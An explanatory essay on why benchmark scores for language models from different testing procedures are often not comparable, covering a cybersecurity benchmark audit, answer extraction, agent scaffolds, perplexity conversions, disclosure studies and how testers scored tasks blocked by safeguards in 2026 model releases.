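The argument for caution has three premises: a score depends on the testing procedure as well as the model, published scores for different models often come from different procedures, and changing the procedure can shift a score by more than the difference between two models' scores. If all three are true, a reader who doesn't know the procedures can't attribute that difference to the models.

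Suppose one tester publishes the score of model A under procedure f, and another publishes the score of model B under procedure g. The gap between them has two parts:

S_f(A) − S_g(B) = [S_f(A) − S_f(B)] + [S_f(B) − S_g(B)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two models' scores under the same procedure. The second is the effect of changing the procedure on model B's score, and it doesn't depend on model A. A reader who has only the two published scores can calculate the sum of the brackets but not either one separately.

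In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, two models' scores on RedSage-Bench depended heavily on whether the harness compared the probabilities of the options or searched the written response for a letter (in per cent):

| | Probabilities | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-4's lead | 27.4 | −40.2 |

If Gemma-4's developer had published 86.6% and Qwen3.6's developer 85.9%, Gemma-4 would have seemed to lead by 0.7 points. With probability scoring as procedure f, the two brackets are 27.4 and −26.7. The 0.7-point gap therefore doesn't show that Gemma-4 has a large lead under one procedure and Qwen3.6 has an even larger lead under the other.

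Published scores often come from different procedures. In 2023, three groups read models' answers to MMLU in three different ways, and the launch charts for Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 showed scores from dozens of attempts next to scores from one. The procedure in a benchmark's paper can also differ from the one in its code. For CyberMetric, a set of cybersecurity questions, the instructions in the paper are to pick tokens partly at random, but the released code in effect always picks the most probable one. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 17.2% with one setting and 57.2% with the other.

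The scoring procedure can change a model's score greatly, but the change is usually small. When Berriche and colleagues applied different extraction rules to the same outputs, the largest difference for any model was 79.7 points, but the median among the eight affected models was only 1.3. Between scoring by answer probabilities and scoring written answers, the largest difference was 40.9 points and the median was 2.8. A 20-point gap between two published scores is therefore some evidence that one model is better, even if the procedures are unknown, while a two-point gap is hardly any evidence. Readers can't tell from a score alone whether the model is one of the exceptions whose score depends heavily on the procedure.

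### The cybersecurity audit

The audit dates from September 2026 and is the most direct test of these premises. It covers eight benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. The ten models are two commercial ones, four general open ones and four that specialise in cybersecurity. Where they could, Berriche and colleagues changed one part of the procedure and left the rest alone. Some of the largest effects were:

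| Change | Model | Before | After | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench: prefix match instead of exact match | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | Same |
| CTI-Bench, causes of software flaws: unreadable answers count as wrong instead of being left out | Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% | Same |
| AthenaBench, severity of flaws: unreadable answers count as the worst possible error instead of being left out | Gemma-4 | 85.4% | 0.0% | Same |
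| CTI-Bench, naming the attacker: credit for related groups | Qwen3.6 | 32.0% | 62.0% | Same |
| RedSage-Bench: output no longer stops at the first line break, and has a higher length limit | Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 85.9% | New |
| SecEval: cap of 16 tokens instead of 5 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% | New |

The first four changes are due only to the metric, because the researchers re-scored stored outputs. The harness could extract an answer from only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both answers were right, so the model scored 100.0% on the readable responses and 0.2% on all of them. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of what the model knows. It scored 70.9% when the researchers reran it with a different prompt and a more flexible way of extracting answers.

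The last two rows show faults in the test setup that changing the metric could not have fixed. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and the harness cut it off at the first line break in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 never answered SecEval's questions because the online service rejects requests for fewer than 16 tokens. The harness graded the error messages instead, and a few contained the right letters by chance.

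The audit also compares two pairs of similar tasks. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to rate the severity of software flaws and to name the group behind an attack, but they rank the ten models very differently. Berriche and colleagues measure the agreement with a version of Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. τ was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attackers. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if there were no ties, the two benchmarks ranked 16 pairs in opposite order for severity and 17 for attackers.

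One difference between the severity tasks is metric direction, meaning whether a high score is good or bad. Severity runs from 0 to 10. CTI-Bench reports the average distance between the model's rating and the correct one, so lower is better. AthenaBench turns this distance into a percentage for which higher is better:

score = 100 × (1 − average distance / 7.7), or 0 if this is negative

An average distance of 1.54 becomes a score of 80. Sorting both lists from high to low will therefore reverse one of them. However, direction alone can't produce a τ of 0.29. If the outputs were the same, both metrics would give the same order (apart from ties at 0) once the reader allowed for direction, or the exact reverse if the reader overlooked it. The benchmarks must also differ in other ways that affect the rankings, such as their questions and how they extract answers.

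Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreement on the attacker tasks mainly to the scoring rules. CTI-Bench has a lenient rule that accepts related groups, while AthenaBench requires the correct one. That explanation is plausible, but the tasks use different questions and have only 50 and 100 of them. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement too.

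Finally, the researchers built a common harness and ran all ten models through it. Nine of the ten moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark, and Gemma-4 rose on all eight. On the computer-security part of MMLU, the original and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six. The choice of questions doesn't explain these shifts, because every shift of three ranks or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of 5,000 random resamples of the questions.

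This is strong evidence that the whole procedure affects rankings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the metric, because the common harness also changed prompts and settings, so the models produced new outputs. GPT-5.4 was reportedly the only model whose rank didn't change. The published table shows it keeping its rank on SecEval, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in its score from 0.3% to 81.4%.

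The common harness's ranking is not the correct one either. Berriche and colleagues list four choices that another tester could reasonably make differently, including whether to give partial credit and whether to read probabilities or text. They grade answers with a language model, although a second judge agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts.

All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity, which the researchers chose partly because faults are easy to detect there. They did not test whether the same faults occur in other fields, but at least one does. When Batzner and colleagues reran old tests from Stanford's HELM, they found that Pythia-6.9B's official responses to a set of reasoning puzzles were all empty. Each response had begun with a line break, and the software cut it off there, as it did with Qwen3.6. *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara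 and Jablonka, 2025), a paper for a workshop on materials design, also reports that small changes in implementation can change how models rank. The same kinds of fault therefore probably occur in many fields, but the audit's figures for how often they occur and how much they matter may not apply outside cybersecurity.

### Whether rankings hold when levels do not

If models ranked the same under every procedure, someone choosing among them could ignore changes in their scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. The best evidence that rankings are stable comes from image recognition. Models that do better on ImageNet, the field's best-known benchmark, also tend to do better on other sets of images, although their accuracy changes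 a lot. When researchers trained the leading model designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is a good reason to trust rankings more than absolute scores, but only when every model has gone through the same procedure. The image studies changed the dataset for all models at once. If one developer uses exact match and another uses prefix match, their scores don't form a common ranking.

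Hardt also doesn't think the stability carries over to current language-model benchmarks. One reason is that many of them combine a large number of tasks, and some ways of combining tasks make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the benchmark averages their ranks. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. If two weaker models are added that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, A's average becomes 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although both models' answers are the same as before.

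Two models' scores may also not be comparable because the models have trained different amounts on tasks similar to the test. Hardt and two colleagues showed in *Training on the Test Task* (2024) that adjusting for this difference significantly changes rankings on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models seemed to have no unfair advantage on ARC and HellaSwag until the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This suggests that the newer models had become better at answering in that format, and had not simply memorised the test.

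According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. One repair is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model a little further on each benchmark's practice questions, producing 1,464 new versions, and then tested these on the usual questions.

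The average τ between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks order (1 − τ)/2 of model pairs differently, so that share fell from 24% to 12% on average. For the two maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

So unequal preparation seems to cause much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the study doesn't weaken the case for a common procedure, because it ran all the models in the same harness, which scored them from probabilities on 22 of the 24 benchmarks. The extra training may also have taught the models what form their answers should take, which would remove some of the faults found in the cybersecurity audit.

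The method measures how good a model could become with some training, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt one. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs an ordinary test of how it performs now, and Zhang and colleagues recommend both kinds. They could include only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and some commercial developers don't let outsiders train their models easily.

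A further argument for stable rankings comes from the cybersecurity audit itself. Berriche and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for the single combined score that accounts for as much of the variation in a table as possible. That one score accounted for 95.25% of the variation across the 23 tasks. It is tempting to conclude that all the tasks rank the models in much the same way, but this doesn't follow. An invented example with four models (scores in per cent):

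| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 |
| B | 88 | 88 |
| C | 86 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 |

Here the first component explains 99.8% of the variation, because nearly all the variation is between D and the other models. Yet the tasks rank A, B and C in opposite orders, and τ is 0. The audit's 95% means that the tasks mostly agree on which models are strong and which are weak. It can't be used to rank models with similar scores, which are the ones people usually want to compare.

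### Testing each model at its best

Testing two models under identical conditions can be unfair. A prompt that one developer wrote for its own model may suit another model badly, so using it for both can underrate the other model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper behind HELM, by contrast, holds that testers should control how they adapt models to a task, because they want to compare the models rather than systems built for that task.

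Results for agents show what is at stake. An agent needs a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. Batzner and colleagues collected these scores on CORE-Bench Hard, in per cent:

| | Claude Code scaffold | CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 42.2 |

The older Opus 4.1 leads Opus 4.5 by 8.9 points when both use CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 leads by 35.6 points when both use Claude Code. A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer model was worse. When each model uses the scaffold that suits it better, Opus 4.5 scores 77.8% and Opus 4.1 scores 51.1%. This is the most useful comparison for someone who can choose the scaffold.

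Comparing models at their best is therefore legitimate, but it compares two systems, each made up of a model and its setup, and testers must put similar effort into both. Suppose ten prompts are equally good for a model, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. A developer who tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a rival's gains those 3 points by luck. Choosing the prompt on separate practice questions avoids this problem.

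The same reasoning doesn't justify using a different metric for each model. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4's best score is 86.6%, based on probabilities, and Qwen3.6's is 85.9%, based on written text. A user who reads the models' replies would benefit only from the ability to write correct answers. It would be better to fix how Gemma-4's text is read. In the common harness, which grades written answers, every model scored at least 75.1% on this benchmark, so Gemma-4's earlier score of 45.7% greatly understated its ability.

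### Scores that can be converted

Scores in different metrics can sometimes be converted into each other. For example, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better), is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

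The average can be per token or per word. If L is the total loss over a text with T tokens and W words, then

perplexity per token = e^(L/T)

perplexity per word = e^(L/W) = (perplexity per token)^(T/W)

The second line follows because L/W is L/T multiplied by T/W, the number of tokens per word. Batzner and colleagues give both versions for two models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column is the natural logarithm of the word perplexity divided by that of the token perplexity:

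| Model | Per token | Per word | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |

OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. Llama's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, cuts words into more pieces, which spreads the same loss over more tokens. This effect can reverse a ranking. A model with a token perplexity of 8 and 1.5 tokens per word has a word perplexity of 22.6, while one with a token perplexity of 10 and 1.2 tokens per word has a word perplexity of 15.8. The second model is better despite its higher token perplexity.

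Researchers often use WikiText perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If someone compressed Llama-2-7B, measured a perplexity of 8.79 per word and compared it with a published 5.47 per token, they would think the damage was severe even if there was none.

The rates of 1.05 and 1.28 tokens per word are inferences that assume the total loss was the same in both measurements, as Batzner and colleagues state. Running each tokenizer on the text and counting the tokens would check them. If OPT's tokenizer produced 1.10 tokens per word, its token perplexity of 10.86 would convert to 13.8, not 12.29. The two programs would then have measured different losses, perhaps because one gave the model more of the preceding text. Such differences do occur. Zhang and colleagues left Gemma models out of their perplexity results because the EleutherAI harness handles long texts in a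 way that made those models' figures unreliable.

Bits per byte avoids the tokenizer altogether. It divides the loss by the number of bytes B, the units in which computers store text, and uses logarithms to base 2:

bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

Scores in bits per byte can be compared between models with different tokenizers, as long as the models are scored on the same text, because the number of bytes depends only on the text. If WikiText had six bytes per word, including spaces, Llama's word perplexity of 8.79 would be 0.52 bits per byte and OPT's 12.29 would be 0.60.

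Dividing by bytes does not make scores comparable across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a character usually takes three bytes in Khmer but one in the Latin alphabet, so a model can look better in Khmer because there are more bytes to divide by. The study compared 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages. The more bytes a language needed for the same content, the better its models scored on bits per byte, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Total loss on translations of the same sentences, with no division, was not significantly related to length, so the study recommends that measure for comparing languages.

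A valid conversion also doesn't make perplexity a measure of usefulness. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ranking base models by perplexity agreed well with their rankings on other tasks after the extra training (τ = 0.78). Agreement was weaker for models that developers had trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51). Such training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

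One version of perplexity can be converted to another because both are calculated from the same total log-probability, but accuracy alone doesn't determine F1. Suppose a test has 100 comments, 10 of them harmful, and a model classifies 90 correctly. If it misses all ten harmful comments and raises no false alarms, its F1 is 0. If it catches all ten and raises ten false alarms, its F1 is 20/30, or about 0.67. To calculate F1, a reader needs the counts of hits, misses and false alarms, or the model's outputs.

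No formula converts an exact-match score into a prefix-match score either. On RedSage-Bench, switching from exact match to prefix match added 79.7 points to Primus-Merged's score and nothing to GPT-5.4's. The gain depends on how often a model adds text after its answer, which the exact-match score doesn't measure.

### Checking two published numbers

A reader can test whether two published scores are comparable by asking five questions:

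1. Did both models answer the same questions? The name of the benchmark doesn't settle this. The paper on SecBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reports 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 are public and 661 of those are in English. When Batzner and colleagues repeated one of HELM's tests with the same instructions, their 1,000 questions had none in common with the official 1,000, because an update to a software library had changed the order of the data.
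2. Did both testers use the same metric? This includes its direction, the extraction rule, partial credit, the treatment of unreadable answers, the number of attempts and the way of averaging.
3. Did the models run with the same prompts, limits and tools? If not, both testers should have made a similar effort to find a good setup, and the result is a comparison of systems.
4. If the procedures differ, is there a way to correct for it or limit its effect? Stored outputs allow re-scoring, and some metrics convert. Sometimes a bound is enough. If 2% of a model's responses were unreadable, the choice between leaving them out and counting them as wrong changes its accuracy by at most 2 points.
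5. Is the gap larger than chance would explain?

For the last question, the standard error of the gap between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions is about

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

A gap between two models' scores could easily be due to chance if it is less than about twice its standard error. For scores of 88% and 86% on 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, so the 2-point gap is well within the range of chance. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the same gap is clearly larger than chance would explain.

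The formula usually overstates the uncertainty when both models answered the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. Suppose that on the 500 questions, the better model alone was right on 20 and the other alone on 10. The models differ on only these 30 questions, so the standard error of the gap is √(30 − 10²/500) / 500, or 1.1 points. The 2-point gap is slightly less than twice that, so even a tester with all the outputs could not be confident that the 88% model is better.

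## What developers and evaluators disclose about their metrics

Readers can answer those five questions only if the testers have published enough about what they did. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. The testers had used different scaffolds, and it was no longer clear which version of the official scaffold one of them had run.

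Four studies and one large database give indirect evidence of how common such gaps are. None of them counts how often developers state their metric in full.

### Model announcements

Developers now present many of their scores in press releases and blog posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark named in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025. The announcements named 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%.

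The study measures whether developers use the same benchmarks, not whether they disclose their metrics. The researchers merged variants of a metric, so "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1" count as one benchmark. If one developer reported pass@1 and another pass@100, the study would still count them as sharing a benchmark. Developers therefore share a metric no more often than they share a benchmark, and probably less often. Some announcements named LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark whose questions change over time, without saying which edition, so the researchers worked it out from the release date and footnotes.

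The 63.2% figure also makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because it gives an obscure benchmark that one company used once the same weight as AIME. The published distribution implies that about 17 of the benchmarks were each used by at least six of the 11 developers, and people mostly compare scores on those. A benchmark that only one developer used can still support a fair comparison if that developer also ran its rivals' models on it. The study also left out technical reports and model cards (documents that describe a model and how its developer tested it), which usually contain more detail than announcements.

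### Technical reports

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines where developers get the scores they report for other models when comparing them with their own. It covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Türkoğlu drew the reports at random, by year, from 64 eligible ones published since 2020 and linked in the documentation of a widely used Hugging Face software library.

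Only 8 of the 40 teams reran all the comparison models under one setup, while 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. The study's table lists another 7 as copying none and marks the remaining 11 "NR", which appears to mean "not reported". Full reruns may be becoming slightly more common, since 6 of the 8 are among the 26 reports from 2024 onwards. Across all 64 eligible reports, an estimated 20% used full reruns, give or take about 8 percentage points for sampling error.

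Copying scores is sometimes the only option, for instance when the other model is no longer available. It does no harm if both teams used the same procedure, but readers can't check this unless the report marks which scores are copied and where they come from.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, independently coded the reports, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. The models had to supply a quotation for each value, and a script checked that the quotation appeared in the report. The first two models agreed about reruns in 85% of reports and about copied scores in 82%. No human has checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly. The sample excludes all closed commercial models and 80 model designs whose documentation links to no paper. Those 80 designs are probably documented worse than the ones in the sample.

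### Benchmark papers

The authors of a benchmark usually choose its original metric. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences, mostly in the years up to 2024. They recorded the kinds of metric each paper used:

| Kind of metric | Used at all | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
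| Partial credit against a correct answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Grading by a language model | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

The reviewers could generally tell what kind of metric a paper used, but the label "exact match" doesn't specify how the harness extracts the answer. In Verma's re-scoring, a different extraction method changed one model's GSM8K score by almost 36 points. Most papers also gave no indication of how much their scores might vary by chance, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

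Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers, but usually only one primary reviewer per paper. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review also does not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which appear in nearly every chart published with a model launch.

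Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit looked more closely at fewer papers. They scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval, using the papers and their public code. Each paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none in each of five areas. The average scores were:

| Area | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
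|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost of running the models | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All areas | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The audit has no separate row for the metric. It covers the grader and partial credit in its first area and the number of attempts in its third, so the figure of 0.38 measures disclosure in general. The agent papers did slightly better than the older papers at disclosing settings and attempts.

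In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, including the scaffold area raises the agent average from 0.36 to 0.38, although they suggest that this area, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, lowers it. Most of the gap between the agent and older benchmarks comes from cost, benchmark version and failures. The text also mistakenly gives all eight agent papers 0.5 on the first area, while the table gives AgentBench a 1.

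One auditor scored everything in a single pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor might change two or three scores by one step. Three such changes would move the agent average by at most 0.04, so the gap between the groups would remain. A bigger limitation is that they hand-picked twelve well-known papers, all of which introduced the benchmarks themselves. People who later publish scores on SWE-bench may disclose more or less than the paper that introduced it. Every 0 in the audit marked an omission, not a false statement.

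### A shared format for results

*Every Eval Ever*, the project by Batzner and colleagues to collect scores in one common format, has a place for most of the details that these studies found missing. A record can contain:

| Part of the record | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| Metric | An identifier, whether lower is better, the type of score and its range |
| Judge | The grading model and its prompt, if a language model did the grading |
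| Score | The value, its standard error or confidence interval, and the number of items |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, tools and similar details |
| Individual items | The prompt, output, reference answer, extracted answer, extraction method and grade |

By May 2026 the project had gathered over 200,000 results on about 22,000 models, in 31 source formats. Some fields were much fuller than others:

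| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of items, for estimating uncertainty | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Length limit | 23% |

These averages give each of the 31 formats equal weight, however many results it supplied. The average share of results that don't identify the service that ran the model is 73% across the formats, but more than 98% of all individual results omit it. The two figures differ because a few sources supply most of the data. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers.

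IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article about the project, appears to mix the two kinds of average. It reports that "model providers" identified the service 2% of the time and disclosed the temperature less than 25% of the time. The 2% is a share of results, while the temperature figure is apparently the average over formats. Neither describes model providers specifically, because most of the results came from papers and public leaderboards. A field may also be blank because nobody copied the information from a paper's appendix, so a blank doesn't prove that the tester withheld it.

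A common format can't supply details that the original tester never recorded. The project accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. A metric identifier also doesn't guarantee that two scores are comparable, as the project's own perplexity example shows. When Batzner and colleagues compared old and new runs of the same benchmarks, the format helped them find differences but didn't always show the cause.

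Conversion can introduce its own scoring rule. If a result from the EleutherAI harness has no numeric grade for an item, the project's converter records a grade of 0 and marks the answer as wrong. For results from HELM, the converter uses an item's exact-match grade if there is one and otherwise compares the output with the reference answer. Someone who re-analyses the individual items could therefore get a different total from the one the original tester published.

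### Two releases from autumn 2026

These problems affect current models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes one model that the company released in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Testers therefore have to decide how to score blocked tasks.

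This problem first arose with Fable 5, released in June. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers who used the model through Anthropic's API got a refusal whenever the safeguards flagged a prompt. They could count the task as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answered flagged prompts automatically, and the switch appeared only in a separate log, so testers who didn't search that log would have credited Fable with Opus's answers.

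The choice still mattered for Fable 5.1. The independent testing company Vals AI ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks in a computer's command line, with two older Claude models as substitutes. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the score is 85.02% if the substitutes' work counts and 79.03% if those tasks count as failures. The substitutes had helped with 23 of 267 tasks, which makes it possible to work out the counts and add a third option:

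| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The substitutes' work counts | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| All 23 count as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| The tester leaves them out | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

Which score is right depends on the question. A customer whose software automatically switches to another model can expect results closer to the 85% score. The 79% score is better for someone who wants to know what Fable 5.1 does on its own, and the 86.5% estimates how it performs on tasks the safeguards allow. Because Vals AI published both of its scores and the number of tasks, readers can choose for themselves. It also states the effort setting (maximum) and the length limit (128,000 tokens), but lists the temperature only as "default", without giving the value.

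The blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that, unless noted otherwise, Anthropic's coding scores for Fable 5 in the June release were averages over five trials at maximum effort. Anthropic took competitors' scores from the competitors' own documents rather than rerunning their models, so readers at least know that the companies' scores come from different procedures. On Terminal-Bench, the safeguards intervened in 20.9% of Fable's trials. Counting all of those trials as failures could have lowered its score by up to 20.9 points.

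Published details can also be wrong. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after the release. The card had said that the model's best result on Vending-Bench used "max" effort when it used "high", and several charts had used the name Mythos instead of Fable. The card lists these changes at the front, where anyone who copied the earlier version can find them.

For Fable 5.1, one of the most striking gains was on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, where a model has to plan and carry out a scientific investigation. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, reproduces these scores from Anthropic's launch table:

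| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% |

The standard errors are between 3.5 and 4.5 points, so the standard error of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is at most about 6.4 points. That gap is 23.6 points, which is far too large to be chance. Chance could explain the other gaps in the table. The benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses three trials per task, provides a small outside check. It gives Opus 5 30.0%, very close to Anthropic's figure.

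OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. The opening does not include how many attempts the model had or how its answers were graded. A more lenient metric could raise these scores by at most two percentage points, but a stricter one, such as pass^8, could lower them substantially.

The page also gives a second percentage for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to a quotation there, Astra used its actions more efficiently than a human baseline 96% of the time, apparently meaning on 96% of the levels. The 99.9% and the 96% measure different things, but a reader who saw them in separate news stories might well think one was a mistake.

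OpenAI gives more context for OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, by reporting the time per task alongside the score. Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The times come from a simulation of delays. Here the time matters almost as much as the score, because someone might accept a slightly lower score for a much faster model. To compare Astra's 72.6% with an Anthropic model's score, a reader would need to know that both companies used the same time or step limit, the same number of attempts and the same rule for partly completed tasks.

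### Checklists, outputs and independent tests

One remedy is to give testers a list of things to report. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to explain their choice of metric, validate any automatic answer extraction and report uncertainty for all their main scores. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire for documenting an evaluation's purpose, construction and method. Batzner and colleagues point out that such documents leave out the low-level details of each run, which their own format is meant to record.

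People can forget to fill in checklists, so it is safer to have the software write the record, as SacreBLEU does with its signature. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer additions of about 30 lines each to two agent programs. These save a file after every run with details such as the grader's version, the number of attempts and whether the score includes partial credit. Their checking program catches missing fields and values of the wrong type, but it would accept a temperature of 999, so someone still has to check that the values make sense.

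Publishing a model's output for each item helps readers more than describing the metric does. Readers can use the outputs to re-score the model, find the grader's errors, and use a paired test to compare models that answered the same questions, which is more precise than an unpaired test.

Independent testers can put every model through the same procedure, and they have less reason to favour a particular one. But only 8 of the 40 technical reports in Türkoğlu's sample included any third-party evaluation. An outside score is also of little use if the tester doesn't explain it. For example, the two Fable scores on Terminal-Bench came from the same tester and the same run.

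Governments have so far asked for little information that would settle a dispute over metrics. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance recommends that testers report uncertainty and share details of their evaluations, but following it is voluntary. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation of their most capable models, and more if the office asks.

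Five samples may reveal a badly broken extraction rule, but they can easily miss a less common fault. If the harness misreads 10% of responses, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows the fault is 41%. With 50 samples, it would be over 99%. The code also concerns tests for serious risks, such as help with weapons, so it doesn't cover most of the scores in a launch chart, and the samples go to a regulator, not to the public.

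### Reasons for keeping details private

The most serious objection to publishing everything is that public test items can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memorization. Publishing only the outputs doesn't fully prevent this, because models often repeat the question in their answers. Bean and colleagues therefore advise benchmark authors to keep some items private.

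Testers can still publish a grade for each item without its text. Readers can then see whether two models failed on the same questions, but they can't try a different extraction rule. *Every Eval Ever* also gives each item a code computed from the question and the reference answer, so two testers can check that they used the same item without showing it to each other. Publishing the scoring program rarely reveals any questions.

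Developers who know the scoring rule can optimise for it more easily, which Baack and colleagues describe as a milder problem than training on the test itself. This seems a weak reason to keep extraction rules secret, because a secret rule mostly penalises models that happen to use another format. If every developer knows that the answer has to follow a certain marker, they can all train their models to use it, and the score will depend more on the answers themselves.

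Cost is a good reason not to rerun every evaluation. Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of repeating the evaluations in their database, and IBM Research gives the upper figure as $370,000. The lowest estimate, which assumes a low-priced model and no judge, is about $4,000. Neither figure includes agents, which can be far more expensive. Vals AI spent $1,481 running Fable 5.1 on one benchmark of five research tasks.

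Cost doesn't justify omitting the description of a test already run, since stating the number of attempts, the extraction rule and the number of unreadable answers takes a few lines. Türkoğlu makes a similar argument about training, where repeating a run can be too expensive to expect, but a developer can at least state that a result comes from a single run.

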